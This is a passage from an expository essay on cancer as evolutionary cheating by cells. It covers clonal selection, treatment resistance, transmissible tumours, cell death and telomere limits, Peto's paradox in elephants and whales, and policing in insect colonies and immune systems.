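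A clone can also be large just because it is old. Schenck, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Homeostasis limits keratinocyte evolution*, simulated skin on a computer and concluded that many of the mutations in skin probably give cells no advantage and arose early in life. This is a good reason not to infer selection from clone size. It's a weaker objection to the comparison of mutation types, since harmless mutations also arise early in life and age should enlarge their clones just as much.

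Selection among body cells is therefore common, but it usually does no obvious harm, partly because most clones stop growing while still tiny. In the eyelid samples, clones with neutral mutations covered 0.15 square millimetres on average, and those with *TP53* mutations only 0.33. Martincorena and colleagues suspect that surrounding cells and crowding limit clones' growth, though the mechanism is unknown. Another reason is that cancer usually needs several driver mutations. Normal skin cells had an average of 0.27 in the genes studied, while squamous cell carcinomas, the skin cancers they most resembled, had 2.7.

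Some driver mutations may protect against cancer. *NOTCH1* mutations occur in about 10 percent of squamous cancers of the oesophagus, but they cover 30 to 80 percent of the normal lining in most of the older donors. Cancers there seem more likely to start from cells without the mutation. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* reports that these mutations help clones spread through normal tissue but impair the growth of tumours. *TP53* mutations show the opposite pattern, occurring in over 90 percent of these cancers but only a minority of normal cells.

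Whether a *NOTCH1* clone cheats depends on the definition. Aktipis and colleagues define cheating as breaking shared rules in a way that benefits the cell, and a clone that divides more than its neighbours arguably does that. But if it replaces them and does their work equally well, its success looks more like ordinary competition. Martincorena and colleagues suggest that mutant clones could still contribute to ageing if the mutations that spread also impair the tissue's function.

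### From a clone to a spreading tumour

A larger clone has more cells in which the next driver can arise. Suppose that a particular second mutation appears in one cell in a million each year. In a single cell with the first mutation, it would take a million years on average to appear, but in a clone of 100,000 such cells it should take about ten. The oldest oesophagus donor had a clone that covered more than 4 square millimetres. All of its cells had one *TP53* mutation, and three smaller clones inside it had each acquired a second.

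Larger genetic changes usually come later. Gains, losses and rearrangements of whole stretches of chromosome are typical of oesophageal cancer but were rare in the normal lining. Lean and Plutynski (2015), in *The evolution of failure*, describe a mathematical model in which chromosomal instability speeds up a tumour's evolution by disabling protective genes, but too much of it kills too many cells, so tumours with an intermediate amount progress fastest.

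To spread, cancer cells must break through the membrane beneath their tissue, enter the blood or lymph, survive the journey and grow in another organ. Most attempts fail. Aktipis and colleagues propose that cheating favours cells that can move elsewhere, because cells that take more oxygen and sugar, or pollute their surroundings with acid, make the tumour a worse place to live.

Tumour cells also get help from normal cells. Lean and Plutynski describe an experiment that mixed human prostate cells with connective-tissue cells and implanted them in mice. When the connective-tissue cells came from a cancer, the tumours were 500 times as large as when they came from a normal prostate. Although tumour cells cheat on the body, they can cooperate with each other. If spreading requires three substances, one cell could acquire the mutations for all three, or three cells could each make one and share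 them. Maley and colleagues note that travelling in clusters has been linked to a greater ability to form new tumours.

### How treatment selects resistant cells

A cubic centimetre of tumour contains about a billion cells. If one in ten million has a mutation that protects it from a certain drug, the drug may kill all the others and leave 100 survivors. The tumour seems to disappear, but when it grows back, nearly all its cells descend from those survivors and the same drug no longer works. The tumour can become resistant this way without the drug causing any mutations, because the drug removes the competitors of cells that were already resistant.

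A small change can protect cancer cells from a drug. Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, blocks an overactive enzyme, and a single change in that enzyme can stop the drug from binding. Other tumours become resistant when their cells stop taking up a drug or stop making a molecule that activates it.

This reasoning supports using several drugs at once. If resistance to a second drug needs a separate mutation that is equally rare, only one cell in 100 trillion will have both, and a tumour of a billion cells will almost certainly have none. If doctors give the drugs one after the other, the tumour can regrow from cells that resist the first drug and, as it grows, acquire resistance to the second. The calculation is optimistic, though, because one mutation can sometimes protect a cell against several drugs, and advanced tumours contain many more than a billion cells.

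Genetically varied tumours should be harder to treat because they are more likely to contain a resistant cell. They do tend to have a worse prognosis, but as Germain notes in *Cancer cells and adaptive explanations* (2012), this correlation alone doesn't prove that selection is acting. A tumour might be both varied and dangerous because it is at a late stage, although the correlation seems to hold independently of stage.

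### In what sense tumours are adapted

Most tumours can evolve only during one patient's lifetime, and Germain doubts that much adaptation can accumulate in that time, although drug resistance looks like an adaptation. He uses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between populations that meet only the bare requirements for natural selection and those in which selection can build complex features step by step. Germain puts cancer cells in the first group, for three reasons.

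- In some cancers, only a small number of stem-like cells can keep dividing for long, so most cells are evolutionary dead ends.
- A cell's success often depends on where it happens to be, which its descendants may not inherit.
- Many benefits, such as new blood vessels, go to a whole region of the tumour and give the cell that caused them little advantage over its neighbours.

He then looks at the best candidates for adaptations and finds that most need only one large change. Loss of *TP53* lets a cell avoid self-destruction, and loss of certain surface markers hides it from the immune system. He thinks the explanation lies mainly in how healthy cells are built, since a complicated system that needs one part to restrain it will malfunction as soon as that part breaks. Selection explains why the broken version becomes common, but not how the behaviour arose.

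Lean and Plutynski agree with Germain that much of what tumours do is a by-product of the body's own evolution. The program that tumours use to break down and rebuild tissue, for instance, evolved to heal wounds. But they think Germain focuses too narrowly on single cells. Whole tumours also vary, and some seed more new tumours than others because of the mix of cells they contain. If the new tumours inherit that mix, selection can favour certain kinds of tumour as well as certain kinds of cell.

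A reviewer of Lean and Plutynski's paper objected that a trait can help a tumour spread without having been selected for that effect. They replied that the trait counts as an adaptation if it now helps some tumours reproduce more than others. This is reasonable in principle, since biologists count feathers as adaptations for flight even if they first evolved for warmth. But selection had millions of years to refine feathers for flight, while a tumour has only a few rounds of spread in one patient, and it is unclear how often its daughter tumours inherit the relevant mix of cells. The evidence for adapted cells is therefore better than the evidence for adapted tumours, and in both cases "adapted" means suited to one body for a limited time.

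### Cancers that outlive their hosts

A few cancers escape this limit because their cells can infect new hosts. In canine transmissible venereal tumour, the tumour cells themselves pass between dogs, mainly during mating, and all of them descend from a single animal that lived several thousand years ago. Tasmanian devils pass on facial tumours by biting each other. Biologists first noticed this disease in 1996 and have since found a second transmissible cancer in devils, with a separate origin.

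Shellfish have similar cancers. Aktipis and colleagues reported a leukaemia-like disease in 15 species of bivalves. In some populations of soft-shell clams, they wrote, it affects about 10 percent of animals for most of the year and up to 95 percent in autumn. They described the origin of the cancerous cells as unclear. Also in 2015, Michael Metzger and colleagues showed that cancer cells from different soft-shell clams matched each other genetically but did not match their hosts. The cells apparently travel through seawater. Researchers have since found contagious cancers in several other bivalves, including one cancer that had crossed from another species.

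These cancers can pass what they gain in one host to the next. Germain sets them aside as special cases, but they offer a test of his view. If ordinary tumours lack complex adaptations only because they run out of time, the dog tumour should have accumulated many. In 2019, Adrian Baez-Ortega and colleagues compared the genes of 546 dog tumours from around the world. They found that chance explained most of the change, with little sign that new mutations were still spreading because they were useful. The tumour's important adaptations may date from its early history, and the method can miss a few useful mutations among many neutral ones. Still, the tumour seems to have gained less over thousands of years than one might expect.

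Transmissible cancers also fit the idea of cheating imperfectly. The first tumour cells exploited the body they belonged to, but every dog that has caught the tumour since was unrelated to its cells. The tumour still meets the definition of Leeks and colleagues, even in its narrow form, because it descends from cooperating cells and uses a dog's blood supply as the dog's own cells do. But it is no longer part of the body it exploits, and its lineage has become something close to a single-celled parasite.

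### Two rival accounts

The dog tumour might suggest that cancer is a return to an older way of life. In 2011, Paul Davies and Charles Lineweaver proposed a version of this idea, in which damage to newer genes reactivates a program from the loose colonies of cells that preceded modern animals. Others compare cancer with single-celled life. In 2017, Anna Trigos and colleagues found supporting evidence in seven types of solid tumour. Genes dating from single-celled ancestors tended to be more active in the tumours than in normal tissue, while genes that arose with animals tended to be less active. One type of *Volvox* mutant, in which all cells start small and then become reproductive, also fits the idea because it seems to resemble an ancestral form.

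The cheating account can explain the same pattern. Mutations that disable the newer controls on a cell would leave its older machinery running, and selection would favour those mutations. The accounts differ more clearly in their predictions about how a tumour develops. A stored program should switch on many genes together, in much the same way in every tumour. Selection should produce separate changes that accumulate one at a time, differ between tumours and help the cell multiply where it is. The clones in healthy skin and oesophagus fit the prediction from selection, at least for the early stages.

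Starvation provides another test of the idea that cancer cells revert to single-celled life. Maley and colleagues note that cancer cells often keep dividing when briefly starved, while healthy cells stop. Fasting may therefore protect healthy cells from drugs that attack dividing cells. Single-celled organisms also adjust their division to the food supply, so cancer cells that had fully reverted should do the same. Partly reverted cells might not, so the idea is hard to refute unless it specifies which behaviours should return.

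The other rival theory places the fault in the tissue. In their 1999 book *The Society of Cells*, Carlos Sonnenschein and Ana Soto argued that cells divide by default and that signals from the surrounding tissue hold them back. In their view, when the tissue's organisation fails, cells multiply whether or not they have mutations. Germain cites several findings that support the idea that a cell's surroundings play a large role. Genetic changes in neighbouring cells can turn the cells lining an organ cancerous, and some cancer cells behave normally after researchers inject them into an embryo. Healthy skin also contains many clones with driver mutations, which shows that such a mutation is often not enough to cause cancer.

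Mutations also matter, however. When researchers put the nuclei of melanoma cells into egg cells, they produced living mice partly made of cells with the melanoma's DNA, but these mice were highly prone to cancer. The new surroundings had reset the cells' behaviour without removing the inherited damage. Transmissible cancers are even harder to explain by tissue alone, because the same line of cells forms tumours in one new host after another, and the tissue of those hosts did not produce the cancer.

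The decisive comparison is between mutated cells in healthy tissue and unmutated cells in disturbed tissue. Experiments suggest that either can lead to a tumour, and the cause may differ between cancers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes how hard it is to identify any one cause that every cancer requires. On the cheating account, cells are cheaters only if they have an advantage that they pass on to their daughters. Cells that multiply only because the tissue around them has failed, and stop when it recovers, are not cheaters because they have no such advantage.

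## Programmed cell death and limits on cell division

Healthy skin contains many clones with cancer driver mutations, yet few turn into tumours, partly because each cell has internal machinery that can stop it from multiplying. Apoptosis kills a damaged cell, while senescence leaves it alive but permanently stops it from dividing. Even an undamaged cell eventually stops dividing, because the ends of its chromosomes get shorter with each division.

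### How a damaged cell kills itself

Radiation, by-products of metabolism and copying errors damage a cell's DNA all the time. Enzymes that detect broken DNA attach phosphate groups to p53, the protein encoded by the gene *TP53*. Healthy cells constantly make p53 but contain little of it, because another protein, MDM2, marks it for destruction. The phosphate groups largely protect p53 from MDM2, so it builds up. It then switches on other genes, including the gene for p21, a protein that halts division while the cell repairs its DNA. According to the review *The occurrence of cancer in vertebrates*, p53 slows growth while the stress on the cell is tolerable and triggers cell death once the stress passes a threshold.

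Whether the cell dies depends on a family of proteins that act on its mitochondria, the structures that supply most of its energy. Some, such as BCL-2, keep the outer membrane of the mitochondria sealed, while others, such as BAX, can punch holes in it. p53 makes holes more likely by raising production of BAX and of proteins that block BCL-2. When holes open, a protein called cytochrome c leaks out and helps to activate caspases, enzymes already present in an inactive form. Caspases cut up other proteins and activate more caspases, so the process soon becomes hard to reverse. The cell shrinks and breaks into small packets, which its neighbours digest.

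*The complex interplay between aging and cancer* explains that a cell can often repair damaged DNA, but a mutation is permanent once it is part of the sequence. After that, the body can only eliminate the cell or stop it from dividing.

Tumours break this chain at different points. More than half of human tumours have lost *TP53* function, according to *Comparative Oncology*. Others keep a working *TP53* but make so much MDM2 that p53 never builds up. In most follicular lymphomas, a cancer of white blood cells, a chromosome rearrangement makes the cells overproduce BCL-2, so they can survive even when p53 is active.

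### Permanent arrest and the division limit

Cells can become senescent, meaning they permanently stop dividing, when they have damage they can't repair or a mutation that keeps driving them to divide. The proteins p53 and RB help to impose this arrest, RB by blocking the genes a cell needs to copy its DNA. Senescence keeps a damaged cell from founding a clone, but the cell stays in the tissue. Tumours escape senescence by losing p53, RB or p16, a protein that keeps RB active.

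The division limit comes from telomeres, stretches of repeated DNA that cap the chromosomes. A cell can't copy the end of a chromosome, so its telomeres shorten at each division, and when they are too short the cell reacts as if its DNA were broken and becomes senescent. Human skin cells in a dish stop dividing after roughly 50 doublings. The enzyme telomerase can rebuild telomeres, but most human body cells don't make it. About nine in ten human cancers switch telomerase back on, and most of the rest lengthen their telomeres by copying from other telomeres.

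The limit of 50 doublings works mainly against lineages that need a long time to evolve. It would not stop a tumour that grew in one go without any cells dying, since 30 doublings are enough to turn one cell into a billion. But if a lineage has to start again from a single cell each time it acquires a driver mutation, and grows to a million cells each time, four rounds take 80 doublings, which is more than the limit allows.

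Repressing telomerase also seems to be an evolved defence, because some mammals don't do it. Mouse cells keep their telomerase active, while rodent species heavier than 10 kilograms repress it in their body cells, as Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*.

### Why a cell would evolve to die

Hamilton's rule easily explains why damaged cells destroy themselves. If a damaged skin cell dies, a neighbour with the same genes can replace it within days, so the loss is tiny. The benefit is a lower chance that the body dies of cancer before it reproduces. Because relatedness between the cells is 1, a gene that makes damaged cells die can spread even if only one such cell in a million would have started a fatal tumour.

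This argument concerns selection among bodies, which built the machinery over many generations. Selection among the cells of one body works against that machinery. A cell that loses *TP53* survives damage that kills its neighbours, and the *TP53*-mutant clones in the oesophagus show that such cells can spread. The instructions for self-destruction are in the same DNA that is damaged, so a mutation can disable them in the cell they should remove. A mutant can't escape being killed by other cells just by breaking its own self-destruct machinery, though it may still evade detection.

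### Why two checks are better than one

Suppose a tissue has a billion cells, and each cell has a one in a million chance of losing a given check during a person's life. With a single check, about 1,000 cells will lose it. With two checks, the chance of a cell losing both is one in a million times one in a million, so the expected number of cells with neither check is 0.001, which means about one person in 1,000 would have such a cell. In general, the expected number is *Nuᵏ* for *N* cells, *k* checks and a chance *u* of losing each.

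The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, so that no single event removes both and losing one doesn't make a cell's lineage more likely to lose the other. Real cells violate both conditions. Division arrest, apoptosis and the response to short telomeres all rely partly on p53, so one mutation can weaken all of them. Cells without p53 also accumulate genetic changes faster. And if each of the 1,000 cells that lost the first check grows into a clone of 100,000, the second check can fail in any of 100 million cells. About 100 of them will lose it, which is 100,000 times as many as the simple calculation gives.

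A second working copy of *TP53* still protects a great deal against cancer. People normally inherit two working copies, one from each parent. Those with Li-Fraumeni syndrome inherit only one, and their lifetime risk of cancer is above 90 percent.

Researchers can also count the changes needed to make a normal cell cancerous by altering connective-tissue cells step by step until they form colonies in a soft gel and tumours in mice. Earlier work put the number at two for mouse cells and five for human cells. The five human changes include the loss of p53 and RB and the addition of telomerase, but also an overactive growth signal, so the number isn't simply a count of checks. Some of these experiments use a single viral protein to disable both p53 and RB, which shows how checks can fail together.

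### Do large animals get less cancer than expected?

If every cell carries some risk of becoming cancerous, a larger body needs better protection. In 1977, the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet don't get vastly more cancer. This pattern, which biologists call Peto's paradox, holds between species but not within them, since taller people and larger dogs get more cancer.

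*Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants* (Abegglen, Caulin and colleagues, 2015) found no link between cancer deaths and body size in 36 mammal species, and *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze and colleagues, 2022) found none in 191. But *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, found that larger species have more malignant tumours. Several earlier studies compared the percentage of animals with cancer, which is unreliable for species with few autopsies. Butler and colleagues instead modelled the number of tumours directly.

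The increase they found is small. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, puts it at roughly 2.5 to 7 percent of animals across a roughly 3,000-fold range in body mass. If risk rose in proportion to the number of cells, nearly every animal at the upper end would get cancer. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) object in *Paradoxical indeed* that Peto never predicted zero correlation, and that a modest one leaves his puzzle intact. Butler and colleagues also conclude that large birds and mammals evolved better control of cell growth, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, reasonably concludes that the strict version of the paradox is false, but that large species still get less cancer than their size predicts.

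The size of the trend is much less certain. Dujon and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that malignant tumours were slightly more common in larger mammal species, but deaths from cancer were slightly less common. Deaths may be less common because larger zoo animals get better care, or because a tumour has to grow bigger to kill them. Both trends sometimes lost statistical significance when the researchers reshuffled the number of autopsies among species. Estimates vary widely even for a single species, and Compton and colleagues cite studies that found malignant tumours in anywhere from 0.4 to 14.6 percent of Asian elephants.

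### Extra p53 genes in elephants

Abegglen and colleagues estimated from 644 deaths of captive elephants that about 5 percent die of cancer, compared with 11 to 25 percent of humans. They also found that African elephants have 20 copies of *TP53* per set of chromosomes, while humans have one. To see whether the extra copies affect cell death, they exposed white blood cells to radiation and measured how many more died than in untreated samples.

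| Source of the cells | Working versions of *TP53* per cell | Additional cell death after radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome | 1 | 2.7% |
| Ten healthy people | 2 | 7.2% |
| One African elephant, tested three times | up to 40 | 14.6% |

Elephant and human cells had similar amounts of DNA damage and repaired it at similar rates, so they differed in how readily they died. Cells from six Asian elephants also died more readily than human cells. But a 20-fold increase in gene copies only doubled the death rate, so most of the copies can't be adding much to it.

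Abegglen and colleagues calculated that a 2.17-fold drop in the mutation rate could offset an elephant's 100-fold larger number of cells. This small drop is enough because it applies to every mutation a cancer needs. If a cancer needs six, the risk falls by a factor of 2.17^6, or about 100. They suggest that doubling apoptosis could lower the mutation rate this much, but that doesn't follow directly from the experiment. If deaths rise from 7 to 15 percent, survivors fall only from 93 to 85 percent. The mutation rate would halve only if the additional cells that died were mainly ones that would otherwise have passed on mutations.

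Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016), in *TP53 copy number expansion is associated with the evolution of increased body size*, tested whether the extra copies cause the difference. Elephant cells activated p53 and died at lower doses of DNA-damaging drugs than cells from hyraxes, aardvarks and armadillos. Silencing the extra copies weakened the p53 response, and adding one copy to mouse cells modestly increased cell death. The researchers also estimated that the extinct mastodon had three to eight extra copies and mammoths about 14, and that the number rose as elephants' ancestors grew larger. This rise with body size fits a role in cancer defence but is only a correlation within one lineage.

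The extra copies are shortened versions of the gene. Sulak and colleagues studied one of them most closely. Its protein probably can't switch on other genes, but it binds to normal p53 and may protect it from MDM2. If so, this copy strengthens the original check and would be little use in a cell that had lost normal p53. Other copies may be real backups. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* describes one that can trigger cell death without switching on genes. Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* reports that adding elephant p53 to human and dog bone cancer cells restored some of the cells' lost functions.

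### Better repair in bowhead whales

Bowhead whales can weigh more than 80,000 kilograms and live for over 200 years, yet Firsanov, Zacher and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for improved DNA repair in long-lived bowhead whale*, found that their cells needed only four changes to become cancerous, one fewer than human cells. Whale cells also had low p53 activity and were no more prone to apoptosis than human cells.

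The whale cells did, however, mutate less. Firsanov and colleagues cut the same gene in cells from whales, humans, cows and mice, and the whale cells most often rejoined the DNA without an error. Whale cells contain large amounts of a protein called CIRBP, which improved repair when the researchers made human cells produce more of it. In terms of *Nuᵏ*, the whale seems to have evolved a lower *u* instead of a higher *k*. But the experiments used connective-tissue cells, and most human cancers start in the cells that line organs and cover surfaces, which may need a different number of changes to become cancerous.

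### The cost of cell death and arrest

A body could reduce cancer further by killing cells at the first sign of damage, but it needs those cells. The brain and heart replace few of their cells, so most losses there are permanent. In the skin or gut, other cells have to divide to replace the dead ones, which shortens their telomeres and risks new copying errors. Frequent cell death also makes room for mutants that resist it. Senescent cells cause harm too, by releasing inflammatory substances that disrupt the surrounding tissue, according to *Cellular Senescence and Aging*. Bowhead whale cells seem to release less of these substances than human cells do.

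Experiments on mice suggest that the harm done by this check depends on how the body controls it. Abegglen and colleagues describe mice with permanently active p53, which resisted cancer but aged early, and mice with extra copies of its gene, *TP53*, under normal control, which resisted cancer and aged normally. Laboratory mice live only a few years, so they might not show the effects of a slow loss of cells. *How elephants beat cancer* lists the possible drawbacks of the elephant's extra copies as an open question.

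Firsanov and colleagues argue that DNA repair avoids this trade-off because it preserves the cell while preventing the mutation. Fruit flies they engineered to produce CIRBP lived longer and survived radiation better. This result is encouraging, but most cells in an adult fly no longer divide, so it is better evidence about ageing than about cancer.

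## Policing of members by other members

A cell that has lost p53 may no longer destroy itself when its DNA breaks, but other cells can still kill it. Biologists call this policing, in which some members of a cooperative system remove or reduce what another member gains by cheating. The best-known example is in honeybees, where workers eat the eggs that other workers lay. Workers can't mate, so their eggs are unfertilised and develop into males.

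*Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, a 2008 review by Ratnieks and Wenseleers, defines punishment as an act that deters its target from behaving selfishly again. In some ants, for example, nestmates attack a laying worker until her ovaries shrink. Reef fish chase cleaner fish that bite them instead of eating their parasites, and the cleaners then bite less. Egg-eating is not punishment in this sense, because it doesn't hurt the worker that laid the egg or teach her to stop. Policing also differs from self-restraint, in which a worker lays no eggs even though nobody would stop her, and from apoptosis, in which the damaged cell kills itself.

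### When costly policing spreads

Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, restates a model from 1995 in which members of a group compete for shares of a common resource. Each member competes with intensity *z*, and the group's average is *z̄*. A member's share is proportional to *z*/*z̄*, but competition is wasteful, so the group's output is only 1 − *z̄*. Without policing, a member's fitness is therefore

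*w* = (*z*/*z̄*)(1 − *z̄*)

Suppose that everyone competes at the same level *z*, and a mutant raises its own level by a small amount *δ*. Its groupmates tend to carry the same mutation, so the group's average rises by *rδ*. (Here *r* counts the mutant as a member of its own group, so it is 1/*n* in a group of *n* unrelated members.) The mutant's share of the resource grows by a fraction (1 − *r*)*δ*/*z*, while the group's output shrinks by a fraction *rδ*/(1 − *z*). The two balance when

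*z* = 1 − *r*

Competition settles at a level that leaves the group producing a fraction *r* of its potential output, where *r* is the relatedness among its members. A group with a relatedness of 0.25 wastes three quarters of that potential, and a group of clones wastes none.

Frank then lets members invest an amount *a* in policing, at a cost of *ca* to themselves. If the group's average investment is *ā*, policing divides a fraction *ā* of the resource equally and prevents the same fraction of the waste:

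*w* = (1 − *ca*)[*ā* + (1 − *ā*)*z*/*z̄*][1 − (1 − *ā*)*z̄*]

A rare mutant that polices a little loses a fraction *ca* of its fitness. It raises its group's average policing by *ra*, which saves *ra*(1 − *r*) of output. Since the group was producing only *r*, this is a proportional gain of *a*(1 − *r*). Policing spreads if the gain exceeds the loss, which means

*c* < 1 − *r*

If *c* is 0.2, policing spreads at any relatedness below 0.8. At a relatedness of 0.95 it spreads only if *c* is below 0.05, and among perfect clones it never spreads. This is surprising because helping that reduces the helper's own fitness normally requires high relatedness. In this model, however, competition ruins groups with low relatedness, so even slight policing is a large improvement. Near-clones already restrain themselves, so policing has little competition left to prevent.

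The result for unrelated members depends on how policing reduces fitness in the model. Policing takes a fraction of the mutant's fitness, which is a small amount in a ruined group. If policing instead reduces fitness by a fixed amount *ca*, however badly the group is doing, the condition becomes *r*(1 − *r*) > *c*. With *c* at 0.1, policing then spreads only when relatedness is between about 0.11 and 0.89, so it still doesn't evolve among near-clones and no longer evolves in large groups of strangers.

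### Why workers eat each other's eggs

Honeybee policing can evolve without making the colony more productive, because it replaces some males with others that are closer kin to the police. A male bee has no father, so all his genes come from his mother. If he is the queen's son, a worker has a one in two chance of carrying any given gene of his. If he is another worker's son, half of his genes come from the queen, and the policing worker shares each of those with a probability of one half. The other half come from his mother's father, and the policing worker shares them only if she has the same father. If the queen mated with *n* males who fathered equal numbers of workers, the overall chance is

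1/4 + 1/(2*n*)

The average relatedness between workers in a bee colony depends on how many males the queen mated with. With one mate it is 0.75, so workers should prefer each other's sons to the queen's. With two mates it is 0.5, and they should be indifferent. Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, which lowers it to 0.3. Workers should then prefer the queen's sons, so a gene for eating other workers' eggs should spread.

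In data from 48 species of ants, bees and wasps, Ratnieks and Wenseleers found that worker policing was more common where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Across 90 species, workers' sons made up 0.14 percent of adult males where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14 percent where they are more closely related to each other's sons. An earlier analysis of 50 species, *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, had found no such effect. According to the same paper, biologists had neglected the other possible reason for policing, that egg-laying workers make a colony less efficient.

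Olejarz and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of worker policing*, think the kinship argument is fragile. Biologists have found policing in every species studied whose queens mate several times, but also in about 20 percent of those whose queens mate once. Olejarz and colleagues object that researchers count the first group as support for the theory and explain away the second by saying that policing makes colonies more efficient. They also derive a condition for policing to spread that includes its effect on colony output. Suppose that queens mate three times, and that the queen's sons make up 95 percent of males when a third of workers police and 96 percent when half do. Under this condition, a 0.2 percent drop in output is enough to keep a policing gene from spreading. Few studies have measured colony output precisely enough to detect such a small effect.

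Relatedness seems to explain part of the difference in policing between species, but policing can also change within a species while relatedness stays the same. In the ant *Camponotus floridanus*, workers in small young colonies leave worker-laid eggs alone, while those in large colonies destroy them, according to *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*.

### Does policing make workers cooperate?

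Workers might refrain from laying because they are related to the queen's offspring, with policing adding little. Ratnieks and Wenseleers test this by calculating how many would lay if nobody policed. Suppose that a large colony has *e* workers that lay and *w* that work. A worker that switches to laying gains about 1/*e* of the colony's males as sons, to whom her relatedness is 1, in place of males to whom it is *r*. She also reduces the colony's output of queens and males by about 1/*w*, and her relatedness to both is *r*. The gain (1 − *r*)/*e* equals the loss 2*r*/*w* when the share of workers that lay is

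(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

Without policing, the predicted share of workers that lay eggs is 14 percent in species whose queens mate once, where relatedness between workers (*r*) is 0.75, and 54 percent in honeybees, where it is 0.3. In honeybee colonies that have lost their queen, policing stops and about 40 percent of workers lay, compared with only 0.01 to 0.1 percent in colonies with a queen. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of policing, because workers without a queen have no more of her eggs to raise and so lose less by laying.

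*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared nine wasp species and the honeybee, and found that fewer workers lay eggs in species where nestmates kill more of the workers' eggs. In colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related, the opposite of what kinship alone predicts. In queenless colonies, fewer workers laid eggs where relatedness was higher. Ten species is a small sample, but this reversal is hard to explain unless both kinship and policing affect how many workers lay.

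Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) argue that because policing makes laying eggs nearly useless, workers evolve self-restraint. The same reasoning applies to larvae. If honeybee larvae could choose, about half should become queens, but only about 0.01 percent do because the adults control their food. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, queens and workers grow up in identical sealed cells, so adults can't control which larvae become queens. Up to 20 percent do, and the workers kill the surplus.

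### Executions in a colony of clones

The ant *Ooceraea biroi* (formerly *Cerapachys biroi*) seems to contradict Frank's prediction about near-clones. It has no queens, its workers reproduce without mating, and relatedness within a colony is about 0.99. Colonies alternate between laying eggs and hunting food for the larvae, whose presence shuts down the adults' ovaries. Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues watched 11 colonies for 13 months and saw ants drag nestmates out of the nest and bite and sting them, often to death (*Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant*, 2013).

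About 85 percent of the attacks happened during the hunting phase, and the victims' ovaries were as active as those of normal ants in the laying phase. Of 201 victims, 92.5 percent belonged to a highly fertile type that makes up about 5 percent of a colony. In eight colonies, victims and attackers were genetically identical at every site tested, so the victims weren't a foreign lineage. Their ovaries apparently did not respond to the larvae, probably because of differences in how their genes were switched on rather than in the genes themselves.

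At a relatedness of 0.99, Frank's condition allows policing only if *c* is below 0.01. But in his model all the disruption comes from competition that selection has favoured, and clonality removes that competition. Clonality doesn't prevent faults in development, and policing can be worthwhile if such faults are frequent or harmful enough. The ants may also have inherited policing from an ancestor that reproduced sexually, but Teseo and colleagues conclude that it now serves mainly to maintain the colony's cycle.

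### Immune cells that kill tumour cells

Teseo and colleagues compare these executions to the immune system's attacks on cancer cells, which also occur among near-clones. Most human cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, held by molecules called MHC class I. If a killer T cell recognises a fragment that healthy cells don't make, such as a piece of a mutated protein, it injects enzymes that activate the target's caspases, which can kill the target even if it has lost p53.

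In 2001, Vijay Shankaran, Robert Schreiber and colleagues gave a cancer-causing chemical to normal mice and to mice without T and B cells, and the second group developed more tumours. They then transplanted tumours from both groups into mice with normal immune systems. The recipients rejected about 40 percent of the tumours from the immune-deficient mice and none of those from the normal mice. The tumours from normal mice descended from cells that the immune system had failed to remove, so immune policing had selected for cells that could evade it.

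Evidence from people is harder to interpret. Organ recipients who take drugs to suppress their immune systems have about twice the usual risk of cancer. But viruses cause many of the additional cancers, so weaker control of infections explains part of the increase.

Some tumour cells evade T cells by no longer displaying MHC class I, but this exposes them to natural killer cells, which attack cells that lack it. Others display PD-L1, a protein that switches off nearby T cells, and drugs that block this signal have given some patients long remissions. Tumours also attract macrophages, immune cells that help wounds heal, which release substances that promote tumour growth and new blood vessels.

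*Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) attributes the spread of the Tasmanian devil's facial tumour to the animals' low MHC diversity, which would keep a devil's immune system from recognising another devil's tumour as foreign. Other research has found that cells of the first of the devils' two transmissible tumours display little or no MHC class I, which would hide them from the immune system even in a devil with different MHC genes.

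### Cell competition

Ordinary tissue cells also remove their neighbours. In 1975, Ginés Morata and Pedro Ripoll studied fruit fly cells with a Minute mutation, which slows growth. A fly made entirely of such cells survives, but normal cells displace them when the two grow side by side. This process, called cell competition, can act against potential tumours. Fly cells that lose the gene *scribble* become disorganised and overgrow if they make up a whole tissue, but a small patch of them usually dies when normal cells surround it. If the patch also has an overactive *Ras* gene, it can survive and form an invasive tumour.

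Cell competition removes weaker cells, so it polices a tissue only when the dangerous cells are the weaker competitors. It can also favour cheaters. In 2004, two research groups found that fly cells with extra Myc, a protein that promotes growth, kill normal neighbours. In the mouse gut, cells without the tumour suppressor gene *Apc* release substances that push nearby stem cells to mature and stop dividing, which leaves more room for the mutants.

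Mutant clones can themselves police tumours. In 2021, Bartomeu Colom and colleagues gave mice a carcinogen and found that most of the microscopic tumours in the oesophagus later disappeared because strongly competitive mutant clones in the surrounding normal tissue displaced them. This may help explain why *NOTCH1* mutations are common in the healthy human oesophagus but rarer in its cancers. However, the clones spread into whatever tissue they could displace and gained nothing specifically from removing tumours.

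### Enforcement and relatedness

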